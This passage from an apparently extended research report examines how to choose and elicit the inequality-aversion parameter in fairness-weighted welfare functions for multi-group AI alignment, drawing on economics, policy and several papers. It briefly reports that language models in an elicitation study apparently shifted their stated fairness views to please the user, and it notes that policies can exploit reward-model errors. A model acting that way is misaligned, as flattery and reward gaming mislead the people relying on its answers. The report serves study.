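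Each setting also needs several runs. In RVPO's 7-billion-parameter experiments, the best scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. At that level of variation, a difference of 0.01 is twice its standard error only with eight runs per setting. Many of the differences in the APPA table are about 0.01. The sweep should report every group's score, preferably from new human judgments, since a policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward models used to train it.

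## What reasons support one degree of inequality aversion over another?

The usual, widely accepted principles don't settle α. When utilities are positive and there are at least three groups, monotonicity, symmetry, separability, continuity, the Pigou-Dalton principle and scale invariance (multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged) narrow the choice to the alpha-fair family, but every α from 0 upwards satisfies all of them.

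The axioms can't fix α because they only constrain how judgements about different cases fit together, so any argument for a particular value needs a further premise. One judgement about a specific case would be enough. Someone who thinks that utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are exactly as good as 0.4 for both groups is committed to α = 1. If she thinks they are only as good as 0.32 for both, she is committed to α = 2, and if 0.5, to α = 0. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, accept that no principle is universally agreed to be the fairest, and treat α as something a manager has to choose.

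### Caution behind the veil

One such premise is that α measures how cautious a person would be if she didn't know which group she would belong to. The mathematics supports this reading, since Atkinson adapted his formula from work by John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow on individual risk aversion. Policy A gives the three groups 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If a person with an equal chance of being in each group is indifferent between that gamble and a certain 0.545, her α is 1. This premise is attractive because it turns a dispute about fairness into a question about prudence, which people can answer for themselves.

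Harsanyi argues for maximizing the sum of utilities, which corresponds to α = 0. He defines utility so that a rational person maximizes its expected value, which means it already reflects her aversion to risk. The veil of ignorance supports a higher α only if the numbers being combined measure something else, such as the share of a group's questions that the model answers well.

The more basic problem is that risk to oneself differs from fairness between other people. Suppose that under one policy, a coin toss decides whether every group gets 0.9 or every group gets 0.2. Under another, half the groups get 0.9 and half get 0.2. Behind the veil, a person faces the same gamble either way, so her attitude to risk can't distinguish the two policies. Only the second creates inequality, and if she thinks it worse for that reason, her risk aversion doesn't capture her view. She might also be happy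 to gamble with her own savings but not with anyone else's. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise warn against confusing the welfare function with the utility function that economists use for risk.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Power means suit this view because the weight of a small gain, u^(−α), depends only on the recipient's own utility. A prioritarian can defend an α above 0 even if the utilities already include everything that matters to each person, including their caution about risk. She also has no reason to make better-off people worse off merely to close a gap.

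However, the view doesn't determine how much priority is right, and it faces a problem even with a single user. Suppose a model can give her a utility of 0.54 for sure, or an equal chance of 0.9 and 0.2. The gamble averages 0.55, so she prefers it if the utilities reflect her own attitude to risk. A rule that averages log u over outcomes (α = 1) treats the gamble as equivalent to a sure 0.42, so it chooses the sure option and overrides her preference, even though nobody else has anything at stake.

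Policy-level aggregation avoids this result because, under it, α makes no difference when only one group is involved. But, as Fan and colleagues objected, it does not give priority to people who actually end up badly off.

### Diminishing returns, counted once or twice

Governments usually justify such weights differently. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, starts from the idea that an extra £1,000 is worth more to a low-income household than to a high-income one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weighting makes a dollar of impact represent the same utility whatever the recipient's income.

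α can be read as a measure of how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. If the value of an extra pound falls by about α percent for each 1 percent rise in income, the sum of people's utilities is an alpha-fair sum of their incomes. Even a strict utilitarian therefore needs α, and the argument has wide appeal because it requires no special concern for equality. But it applies to incomes, whereas reward scores are already supposed to measure utility.

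A developer who applies alpha-fairness to rewards may correct for diminishing returns twice, because the rewards may already reflect them. Suppose a group's reward is the square root of the amount of help it gets, and two groups get 0.81 and 0.04 units of help. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. A little extra help already raises the plain sum of rewards 4.5 times as much if it goes to the second group instead of the first. With α = 1, it raises alpha-fair welfare about 20 times as much. A prioritarian could defend the factor of 20, but a developer who chose α = 1 only because of diminishing returns could not. A developer can check for this problem by plotting each group's rewards against something countable, such as the number of its questions that the model answers correctly.

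People's concern for others can cause double counting too. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe point out in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* that participants may care about inequality itself, and that the usual questions about what each person wants to receive don't capture this. In their main case, a person's adjusted utility is her own utility, minus *a* times the average amount by which others are ahead of her, minus *b* times the average amount by which others are behind. The designer then maximizes the sum of the adjusted utilities. They prove that the resulting loss in the sum of unadjusted utilities grows at most linearly with the level of inequality aversion and doesn't depend on the number of participants, though a single participant's sacrifice can grow with that number.

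If each group in the three-policy example has a = b = 0.2, the adjusted sums are 1.72 for A, 1.82 for B and 1.65 for C, so the utilitarian rule now picks B instead of A, even though α is still 0. Under A, the adjusted utility is 0.06 for group 3 and 0.83 for each of the other two. With α = 1, a small gain for group 3 would then get about 14 times the weight of the same gain for group 1, compared with 4.5 times under the original utilities.

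Whether this happens in preference training depends on what the developer asks annotators. Annotators asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" will mostly respond from self-interest, while those asked "Which answer is better?" may also consider other users. A developer who wants α to represent concern for fairness has a reason to ask the first question.

### Axioms that pick a point

Stronger axioms can fix α without appealing to risk or priority. For example, requiring the ranking of outcomes to stay the same when any one group's utilities are rescaled leaves only Nash welfare (α = 1). This helps a developer who can't compare the groups' units, but it also hides real differences in what the groups have at stake. Nash welfare also needs a zero point for each group's utility, which comparison data don't supply.

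In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach the same point on the range by a different argument. They train a 3-billion-parameter assistant to maximize √(UL), the geometric mean of a score U for the user's welfare and a score L for the model's. U combines answer quality (weight 0.5), short answers (0.2) and quick reasoning (0.3). L combines answer quality (0.4), short answers (0.2), and the format and quality of the model's reasoning about the conversation as a game (0.4).

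Two main reasons are given for using the geometric mean (α = 1). It is zero whenever either score is zero, so training can't ignore one side, and further gains to the better-off side count for less and less. The first reason rules out every α below 1, but it holds for every α from 1 upwards, including the harmonic mean and the minimum. The second holds for every α above 0. Together they support an α of at least 1, but they don't favour 1 over 2 or 10.

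The choice of mean also matters little for most answers, because U and L share many components. An answer with 0.8 for quality, 0.5 for length, 0.5 for speed and full marks for reasoning has a U of 0.65 and an L of 0.82, so the arithmetic mean is 0.735, the geometric mean 0.730 and the harmonic mean 0.725. The results differ more for a useless, long and slow answer with full marks for reasoning, which scores 0.2 by the arithmetic mean and 0 by the other two. Zhu and colleagues also report that higher values of √(UL) go with higher user ratings, but the arithmetic mean of two such similar scores would probably show the same pattern.

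It is also unclear why fairness should apply between a user and a model whose "welfare" consists largely of cost and format. The geometric mean may still be a sensible way to balance these criteria, but neither the veil of ignorance nor priority for the worse off supports it here.

### A cap on the loss of efficiency

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α by deciding how much total utility one is willing to give up. They call the loss, as a share of the highest possible sum, the price of fairness. Their bound covers n parties with the same highest achievable utility and a convex set of options, which randomizing between policies can provide:

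loss ≤ 1 − min over x from 1 to n of [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x]

At α = 1, the fraction simplifies to x/n + 1/x − 1/n. It is smallest at x = √n, so the bound is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or 25 percent for four parties.

A small network with two links of capacity 1 reaches this bound exactly. It has two short connections, one on each link, and two long connections that use both links. The highest total is 2, when the short connections get all the capacity. Nash welfare gives each short connection 1/2 and each long one 1/4, for a total of 1.5. According to *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), the α = 1 bound is tight whenever the number of parties is a perfect square, and the maximin bound is tight for any number.

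A second theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues limits how far the worst-off party's utility can fall below its level under maximin. For four parties, the two formulas give these worst cases:

| α | Largest loss in the sum | Largest loss in the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| ∞ | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues read an α of "about 1" off their chart for a manager who will accept a loss of at most 20 percent in the sum. But their formula gives a loss of 25 percent at α = 1, and a 20 percent cap requires an α of about 0.6. They also suggest α = 2 for someone who wants to balance the two losses, and the table shows that this value does so.

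The method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on past data. Bertsimas and colleagues apply it to air traffic, where regulators must divide delays among airlines in bad weather. If the regulator chose α from historical cases, the airlines would have reason to fight over which days to include. Groups of users could similarly argue over which prompts a developer should test.

The actual loss can be far smaller than the worst case, though. In the three-policy example, the groups' highest achievable utilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55. A version of the bound for unequal maximums allows a loss of up to 30 percent at α = 1, but the rule picks policy B and loses only 5 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues advise that, with four parties, anyone who wants an α above 2 might as well use maximin, because the bound on the loss hardly rises after that. That advice would be poor here, where the actual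 loss is 5 percent at α = 2 and 17.5 percent under maximin.

The bound also grows with the number of parties. At α = 1 it is 47 percent for ten parties and 81 percent for a hundred, so a developer with a fixed cap would have to choose a lower α just because she divided users into more groups. The percentage also depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. Adding 1 to every utility cuts the loss from choosing C over A from 17.5 to 7 percent.

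Most importantly, a developer who uses a cap to choose α still has to explain why the cap should be, say, 20 percent. A developer with a firm view about the cap can impose it directly, without choosing α, by maximizing the minimum utility while keeping the sum of utilities above a set level. In the example, if the sum must stay within 10 percent of its maximum, the best policy is a mixture of 60 percent B and 40 percent C, which gives group 3 a utility of 0.52.

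### Values from public policy

One option is to borrow a value that a government already uses. HM Treasury sets a group's welfare weight at (national median income / group's median income)^1.3, after adjusting incomes for household size. A pound for a group at half the median income therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for a group at the median. The 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence on how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises.

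The Treasury has used a different value of the same elasticity to discount future benefits. The February 2026 version of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. HM Treasury (2025) had announced an independent review of its approach to discounting, and the review's conclusions appeared in June 2026.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, which allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income using an inequality aversion of 1.4. This gave a weight of about 2.6 at half the median income. The past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis unanimously opposed the proposal. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of January 31, 2025, directed the office to revoke the circular and restore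 the 2003 version, which it did that February (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*).

These numbers are close together because they all estimate how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as their incomes rise. They do not measure how much a government cares about equality of well-being, so a government that uses 1.3 for incomes could consistently use α = 0 for utilities. The 2023 circular did not even extend its weights to risks of death.

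Surveys on health inequality concern yet another quantity, for which the same moral attitude can produce a very different α. Suppose a respondent would give health gains five times as much weight in a group with 62 years of healthy life expectancy as in a group with 74. Because 74 is only 1.19 times 62, this requires an α of about 9. For two groups whose incomes differ by a factor of three, a fivefold weight requires an α of only about 1.5. The α for health also depends on the age from which healthy years are counted. If the survey counted only those after age 50, the groups would have 12 and 24 years, and the fivefold weight would require an α of 2.3.

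Reward-model scores have no natural zero, unlike incomes and lifespans, so the effect of a given α depends on where the developer sets zero. With α = 1.3, a small gain to a group at 0.2 counts about seven times as much as the same gain to a group at 0.9. Adding 1 to every score changes none of the predicted choices but cuts that ratio to 1.8. The Treasury's value for α is harder to adopt than its reporting rule, under which analysts who use welfare weights must show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones, so that decision makers can see what difference the weights made.

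## Can the parameter be learned from people's judgments or past decisions?

A developer can ask people to choose between outcomes and work out which values of α fit their choices, instead of arguing for a value. Suppose someone accepts the utilities in the three-policy example and chooses B over A. If a power mean with equal weights describes her view of fairness, her α is above about 0.33, because A ranks higher at every lower value.

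A second comparison narrows the range. Policy C gives every group 0.55, and A is as good as C at α ≈ 0.96. If she chooses A over C, her α is between 0.33 and 0.96. If she chooses C, it is above 0.96, and the developer can go on comparing A with other equal outcomes.

| Options | Her choice | Range for α afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | above 0.33 |
| A or 0.55 for every group (C) | C | above 0.96 |
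| A or 0.415 for every group | A | 0.96 to 2 |
| A or 0.49 for every group | 0.49 for every group | 1.4 to 2 |

Comparing a policy with one that gives every group the same outcome works well because the ranking changes at most once as α rises. For other pairs, the ranking can change more than once, so a single choice can fit two separate ranges of α. For example, someone who chooses the earlier policy D = (0.95, 0.5, 0.5) over E = (0.72, 0.72, 0.48) could have an α below about 0.47 or above about 18.

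A developer who only has to choose between A, B and C could stop estimating α much earlier, because B is best for every α between 0.33 and 12. A precise estimate is useful mainly when the same rule has to be applied to too many choices for people to review one by one.

### Learning from past decisions

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study what one can infer from past decisions. One example is the thousands of decisions US health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as closing schools, which helped medically vulnerable people and probably hurt students and parents. Their method assumes that everyone's utilities are known and positive, and that the decision maker ranks options by a weighted power mean of those utilities. It then estimates the exponent p = 1 − α and, if necessary, each person's weight.

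Learning α is easier when the decision maker also gives each option a welfare score. If the weights are known, one exact score for an option with unequal group utilities determines α. For example, someone who scores A at 0.545 has an α of 1. If the scores are noisy, the method picks the exponent that minimizes squared error.

Officials rarely put a number on welfare, but which option they ranked higher can be inferred from their choices. With d people, the ranking of two options can change at most 2d − 1 times as p varies, or d − 1 times if the weights are equal. Power means can therefore produce at most (2d − 1)m + 1 of the 2^m conceivable patterns of answers to m comparisons. With three people and equal weights, for example, they can produce at most seven of the eight conceivable patterns for three comparisons. Because the family is so restricted, the number of comparisons needed to learn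 p grows only with the logarithm of d.

| Data | Growth with known weights | Growth with unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | none | d log d |
| Comparisons | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with more errors in close calls | none | d log d |

An error rate of 10 percent multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 1.6, and a rate of 40 percent multiplies it by 25. The last row uses a more realistic model of errors:

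P(u is chosen over v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(log M(u) − log M(v))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of welfare in place of the reward, and τ measures how reliable the decision maker is. At τ = 10, someone with an α of 1 chooses B over A 80 percent of the time, but someone with an α of 0.5 only 58 percent of the time. In this model, the number of comparisons needed also grows with the square of log(highest utility / lowest utility), so utilities near zero are again a problem.

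These results guarantee good predictions but not an accurate α. If no past decision depended on whether α was 2 or 20, both values predict the past equally well but may lead to different choices in a new kind of decision. The guarantees are also very conservative. For three people with known weights and error-free comparisons, the formula requires about two million comparisons to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the learned exponent's error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

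Unknown weights make α harder to interpret. Someone with an α of 0 also chooses B over A if she gives group 3 more than 40 percent of the total weight. To tell whether a person dislikes inequality or favours group 3, the developer can swap groups 1 and 3 and ask about (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7, 0.7). A person who dislikes inequality still chooses the second option, while a utilitarian who favours group 3 now chooses the first.

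Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on data from a US nonprofit that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued each possible recipient of a donation, but Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the welfare judgments from a power mean with a known exponent p and random weights. With enough data and little noise, the method came close to the true weights and predicted about as well as the true parameters. The exponent was harder to recover from comparisons when it was −1.62 (α = 2.62) than when it was 1.62 (α = −0.62, which favours the best-off), probably because changes in p affect the predictions less when p is negative. This is a drawback because a negative p means an α above 1, a range that matters to anyone concerned about the worst-off.

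Because the simulated judgments came from a power mean, the experiment can't show whether real decision makers follow one.

### Binary search

A developer who can choose the questions needs far fewer answers. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of binary search, in which each question rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. The paper describes outcomes by the harm to each group and searches for the exponent q of malfare, the power mean of these harms. Malfare equals the average harm when q = 1 and approaches the highest harm as q → ∞.

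An ordinary binary search cannot be applied directly to q because the range from 1 to infinity has no midpoint to test. Equal steps in q also change malfare by very different amounts. Take three groups with equal weights and harms between 0 and 1. If one group suffers a harm of 1 and the others none, malfare is (1/3)^(1/q), which is 0.33 at q = 1 and 0.58 at q = 2. Between q = 50 and q = 100, no outcome's malfare changes by more than about 0.011. A search that spaced its questions evenly across these two intervals would use most of them on differences that hardly matter.

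Becquey and colleagues therefore define the distance between two exponents as the largest difference between their malfare scores for any outcome. For three equal groups, the whole range from 1 to infinity is then only 0.67 long, and its midpoint is q ≈ 2.7. With other weights these distances may not add up along the range, so the method uses a slightly larger measure that does. Finding the malfare function to within ε takes at most about

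log₂(length of the range / 2ε)

questions. With three equal groups and ε = 0.0001, 12 questions are enough, and halving ε adds only one more. No method can do much better, because a yes-or-no answer cannot reliably rule out more than half of the possibilities. For many equally weighted groups and a search between q₁ and q₂, the number of questions grows in proportion to log(log(q₂/q₁)/ε).

The bound assumes that every answer is correct. The last questions compare outcomes whose malfare differs by only a few ten-thousandths, which few people could rank reliably. A basic binary search also never returns to a range it has ruled out, so it can't recover from a wrong answer. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all 12 would be right only 28 percent of the time.

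### Do language models have a stable α?

Becquey and colleagues tried their method on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4, asking each model to choose between outcomes in scenarios such as disaster relief. They ran 100 searches from each end of the range and varied the groups' weights between runs. The searches took 10 questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

The results depended on where the search began. In the disaster scenario, all four models ended up close to utilitarian when the search started at q = 1, but tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. If a model's answers came from one fixed malfare function, the starting point would affect which questions it was asked but not the final value. The proposed explanation is that models try to please the user and infer the user's view from the first questions. Asking some random questions first might reduce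 this effect, but the experiment did not test this.

A value of q from a single search, however precise, is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do elsewhere. A developer could at least search from both ends, swap the order of the options, and check whether the fitted value predicts answers to questions outside the search.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined allocations over many rounds instead of single choices. Each of 20 language models assigned mathematics and question-answering tasks to 12 smaller models of very different ability. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them, and fairness was 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient got. The score was based on the product of the two. It resembles welfare with the ordinary Gini weights, except that its two factors are calculated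 from different quantities.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that favours the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Rule that favours recipients with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

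Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. All the models distributed tasks much less equally than random assignment. But none reached more than 57 percent of the efficiency of the first simple rule, so their allocations were also poor by utilitarian standards. Some models relied too much on recipients' initial ratings and too little on actual results. Inequality that comes from choosing the wrong recipients is weak evidence about a model's α.

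The allocations also changed with the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points.

### What people choose

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of very different quality. The assistant could either help the players with the worst fields or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

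In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their position. In the second study, participants later imagined another round in a new position. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain from the other principle, 66 percent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position.

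The reasons people gave suggest that choices behind a veil reflect fairness more than caution. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in these choices, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5 percent. However, participants explained their choices afterwards and may have used the word "fair" to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the charts of who would get what. The veil then had no statistically significant effect. With 196 usable participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that wording matters even when the outcomes are the same.

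These studies can't supply a value of α, because a choice between two principles gives only one limit on α, like the choice of C over A. Studies that compare two specific values have the same problem. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked US adults to pick the "best compromise" among three proposals for three groups. When Nash welfare (α = 1) and the sum (α = 0) favoured different proposals, 54 percent of answers matched Nash welfare and 17 percent matched the sum. When charts illustrated the numbers, 67 to 76 percent matched Nash welfare.

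One question included savings on medical visits of (1, 101, 101) dollars and (51, 51, 51) dollars. The sum favours the first, while Nash welfare (α = 1) and every other α above about 0.47 favour the second. Choosing the second therefore doesn't show that a person's α is 1. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred Nash welfare to the minimum, which suggests an intermediate α but doesn't identify its value. People also had trouble understanding the questions. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 percent of people who weren't shown charts picked it, barely more than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

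### When the estimate describes something else

When α is estimated from a decision, anything the model of the decision leaves out is attributed to inequality aversion, including errors in the utilities. If group 3's true utilities are 0.1 higher than the developer thinks, choosing B over A implies an α above 0.48 instead of 0.33. If they are 0.1 lower, it implies only an α above 0.23. Past decisions also depend on what the decision maker believed at the time. An official who chose A because she overestimated its benefit to group 3 would look indifferent to inequality.

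The curvature of utility causes a similar problem. In *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, Gehrke and González Amador (2026) had 246 parents in Mexico divide tokens between two of their children. The tokens determined how many sessions of an AI course each child could attend. If a child's utility is the number of sessions raised to the power φ, the parents' choices reveal only the product of φ and p. A product of 0.25 could mean φ = 1 and α = 0.75, or φ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. To separate φ from α, the researchers also asked parents how much they would pay for an extra session at different starting levels.

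People may also follow a rule that no power mean can represent. Some earlier veil-of-ignorance experiments cited by Weidinger and colleagues found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the total. Someone who follows this rule with a minimum of 0.3 chooses (0.9, 0.9, 0.35) over B, which implies an α below about 1.5. She also chooses 0.3 for everyone over (0.9, 0.9, 0.29), which implies an α above 33. No single α fits both choices, but a binary search would still return one, and its value would depend on which questions she was asked.

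The size of the stakes can also matter. Under a power mean, halving everyone's utility under both options never changes which is better. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion (2026)* develops welfare functions whose aversion to inequality rises or falls with scale. A person with such views would seem to have one α for small benefits and another for large ones. The developer can check whether a single α is a reasonable summary by including some questions that test the assumptions, such as the same comparison at two scales.

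### Combining different people's answers

People disagree about α even when each person's answers are consistent. Of the parents studied by Gehrke and González Amador, 10.6 percent maximized the total number of sessions (α = 0) and 12.6 percent equalized as far as they could (α → ∞). The other 76.8 percent were in between, with a median α of 0.5 but a mean of 2.64, because some had very high values. Over all the parents, the mean is infinite, while the median is still close to 0.5. Oparina (2026) found a similar median of 0.48 in a representative UK sample of 2,068 people, but its questions were about life satisfaction, so the two numbers measure different things.

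The median is an obvious candidate because extreme answers can't move it far. It also often agrees with a majority vote. If three people have α values of 0, 1 and 20, the median selects B, and B beats both A and C by two votes to one. But the median and the majority can disagree, because people with very different values of α may want the same policy. If the values are 0.2, 1 and 25 and the options are D and E, the median of 1 selects E, although the other two people prefer D.

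Voting on policies avoids that problem, but people may vote for their own interests. Atella and colleagues (2004) simulated a poll in which Italian households voted for the price policy they preferred and so, indirectly, for a degree of inequality aversion. The median voter decided the result. Because the simulated households voted in line with their own incentives, the winning degree of inequality aversion reflects who gains from each policy as well as any view about fairness.

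A developer could also average people's welfare scores instead of their α values. With α values of 0, 1 and 20, the average of the three power means is 0.475 for A, 0.596 for B and 0.550 for C, so B wins. This works even if someone's α is infinite, because her score is then the minimum. But the result depends on the formula. With alpha-fair sums instead of power means, the third person's scores are so large that they outweigh the other two people's, and C wins. An average of power means is generally not a power mean, so no single α describes the combined rule. Le Breton and colleagues (1985) studied the general problem of combining people's inequality-averse rankings into a social ranking of the same kind, and agreed with Amartya Sen that arriving at such judgments is harder than combining them.

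Fitting one α to everyone's pooled answers is the easiest method, but disagreement can then look like noise. If half the respondents have an α of 0 and half have an α of 20, every comparison between A, B and C splits evenly. A model with a single α would treat these answers as random, even though each person answered consistently. To detect this, the developer has to collect several answers from each person and record who gave them.

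## Can a few policies cover the whole range of parameters?

A developer can avoid eliciting a single value of α by finding a small set of policies, called a portfolio, that works for every value. Whichever value turns out to be right, one policy in the portfolio should come close to the best achievable welfare for that value.

In the three-policy example, B does well on its own. Its power mean is 95 percent of the best at α = 0, where A is best, and 91 percent under maximin, where C is best. In between, it never falls below 91 percent of the best, even if the developer can also randomize between the three policies. The table gives the lowest percentage for each possible portfolio, using the best policy in the portfolio at each α.

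| Portfolio | Lowest share of the best power mean | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | maximin |
| B | 91% | maximin |
| C | 82.5% | α = 0 |
| A and B | 91% | maximin |
| A and C | 88% | α ≈ 0.96 |
| B and C | 95% | α = 0 |

Policies A and C are each the best at one end of the range, but together they cover it less well than B alone. A developer who trains only for the sum and the minimum can therefore miss the most useful policy.

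### How the search works

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a portfolio for any target share γ. It works for both expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns. The algorithm relies on the fact that neither a policy's power mean nor the best achievable power mean rises as α rises. So if a policy's power mean at a high α is at least γ times the best achievable at a lower α, the policy meets the target at every α between the two.

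With n groups, the algorithm starts by finding the best policy at α = 1 + log n / log(1/γ). At this α and above, any policy's power mean is at most 1/γ times its minimum, so the chosen policy also meets the target at every higher α, including maximin. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the lowest α at which this policy still meets the target. It finds the best policy for that α and repeats the process until it reaches α = 0.

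With γ = 0.9, the search in the example starts at α ≈ 11.4, where B is best with a power mean of 0.552. This is less than 90 percent of A's 0.667 at α = 0, so the algorithm tries the midpoint, α ≈ 5.7. The best power mean there is 0.587, and 0.552 is 94 percent of it, so B covers the upper half of the range. At the next midpoint, α ≈ 2.9, B's power mean is 0.610. This is more than 90 percent of 0.667, so B covers the rest too. The algorithm returns B alone after finding the best policy at four values of α.

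Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio never needs more than about

2 log κ / log(1/γ) + 2

policies, where κ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. Between one policy's starting point and the next, the best achievable welfare rises by a factor of at least 1/√γ, except possibly in the last step, and it can't rise by more than κ in total. The number of groups doesn't affect this limit, and it affects the number of searches only through log log n. The limit is loose, however. With κ = 4.5, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.2, it allows 30 policies in the example, where one is enough.

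The portfolio idea comes from research on where to place facilities such as clinics. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) studies it for costs instead of utilities and finds that the number of solutions required depends on the family of objectives. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of people for the cost version of power means, but some problems need vastly more solutions for the cost version of generalized Gini functions when every possible set of weights is allowed. A developer who varies only δ avoids this difficulty, because Gini welfare with scaled weights also falls steadily as δ falls, so the same kind of search works. B again reaches at least 91 percent throughout.

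### Nearby values of α

The algorithm can skip most values of α because a small change in α changes welfare only slightly. Kim and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the power mean changes by at most κ log κ when α changes by 1. With κ = 4.5, this limit is 6.8, which would allow welfare to change by a factor of about 870. The bound is therefore informative only for tiny changes in α.

A much tighter bound on how fast the logarithm of a policy's power mean changes with α is (log κ)²/8, or 0.28 in the example. The rate is at most half the largest possible variance of the groups' log utilities, and numbers within a range of width log κ can't have a variance above (log κ)²/4. Policy A comes close to this limit between α = 1 and α = 2, where the logarithm of its power mean falls by 0.27. With a bound of 0.28, changing α by 0.1 changes any policy's welfare by less than 3 percent, and the policy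 that is best at one α is less than 3 percent below the best at an α that is 0.1 away.

Kim and colleagues use their version of this result to justify starting each new training run from the policy for a nearby α. That should often save time, but policies with similar welfare can still be very different. At α ≈ 0.33, A and B have equal power means, although group 3 gets 0.2 under one and 0.5 under the other. A training run that starts from B, the policy for α just above this point, may have to change it a lot to reach A, the policy for α just below.

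### A cheaper search and three experiments

Finding the best policy for a given α can require a full training run. For developers with a fixed budget, Kim and colleagues propose a heuristic that keeps every policy it finds. It first tries a high value of α, then α = 0. For each interval between the values it has tried, it computes how much of the best welfare at the lower end is achieved by the policy from the upper end, as a share. It then tries the midpoint of the interval with the lowest share.

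They tested both methods on three problems. In the first, an aid agency divides resources among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster. The second uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health information to mothers by automated calls. The task is to decide which of 2,100 women also get a call from a health worker. In the third, a simulated taxi serves four routes. The table gives the lowest share of the best power mean over a grid of values of α. The last column shows the average result for portfolios built from randomly chosen values of α.

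| Problem | Policies kept | Main algorithm | Searches it used | Heuristic | Random α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 |
| | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| | 4 | 0.982 | 25 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
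| | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Small portfolios clearly can cover the range in these problems, but the case for the particular search methods is more mixed. The main algorithm's best results took 62 to 144 searches. That is practical here because the algorithm chose from existing policies, such as 200 candidates for the health calls, but with a language model each search could mean a training run. The heuristic needs only one search per policy it keeps, but so does choosing α at random, which did slightly better for the health calls with two or four policies.

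The taxi portfolio with eight policies also missed its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this problem, because it requires positive rewards and the taxi gets 0 for moving and −10 for an invalid pickup or drop-off.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh of Carnegie Mellon University describe "representative sets" of policies that stay near-optimal across many aggregation rules. They mention one algorithm with guarantees and one heuristic for limited budgets but cite no paper. The description fits *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, so it is probably the same work and not separate evidence.

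### Portfolios of language models

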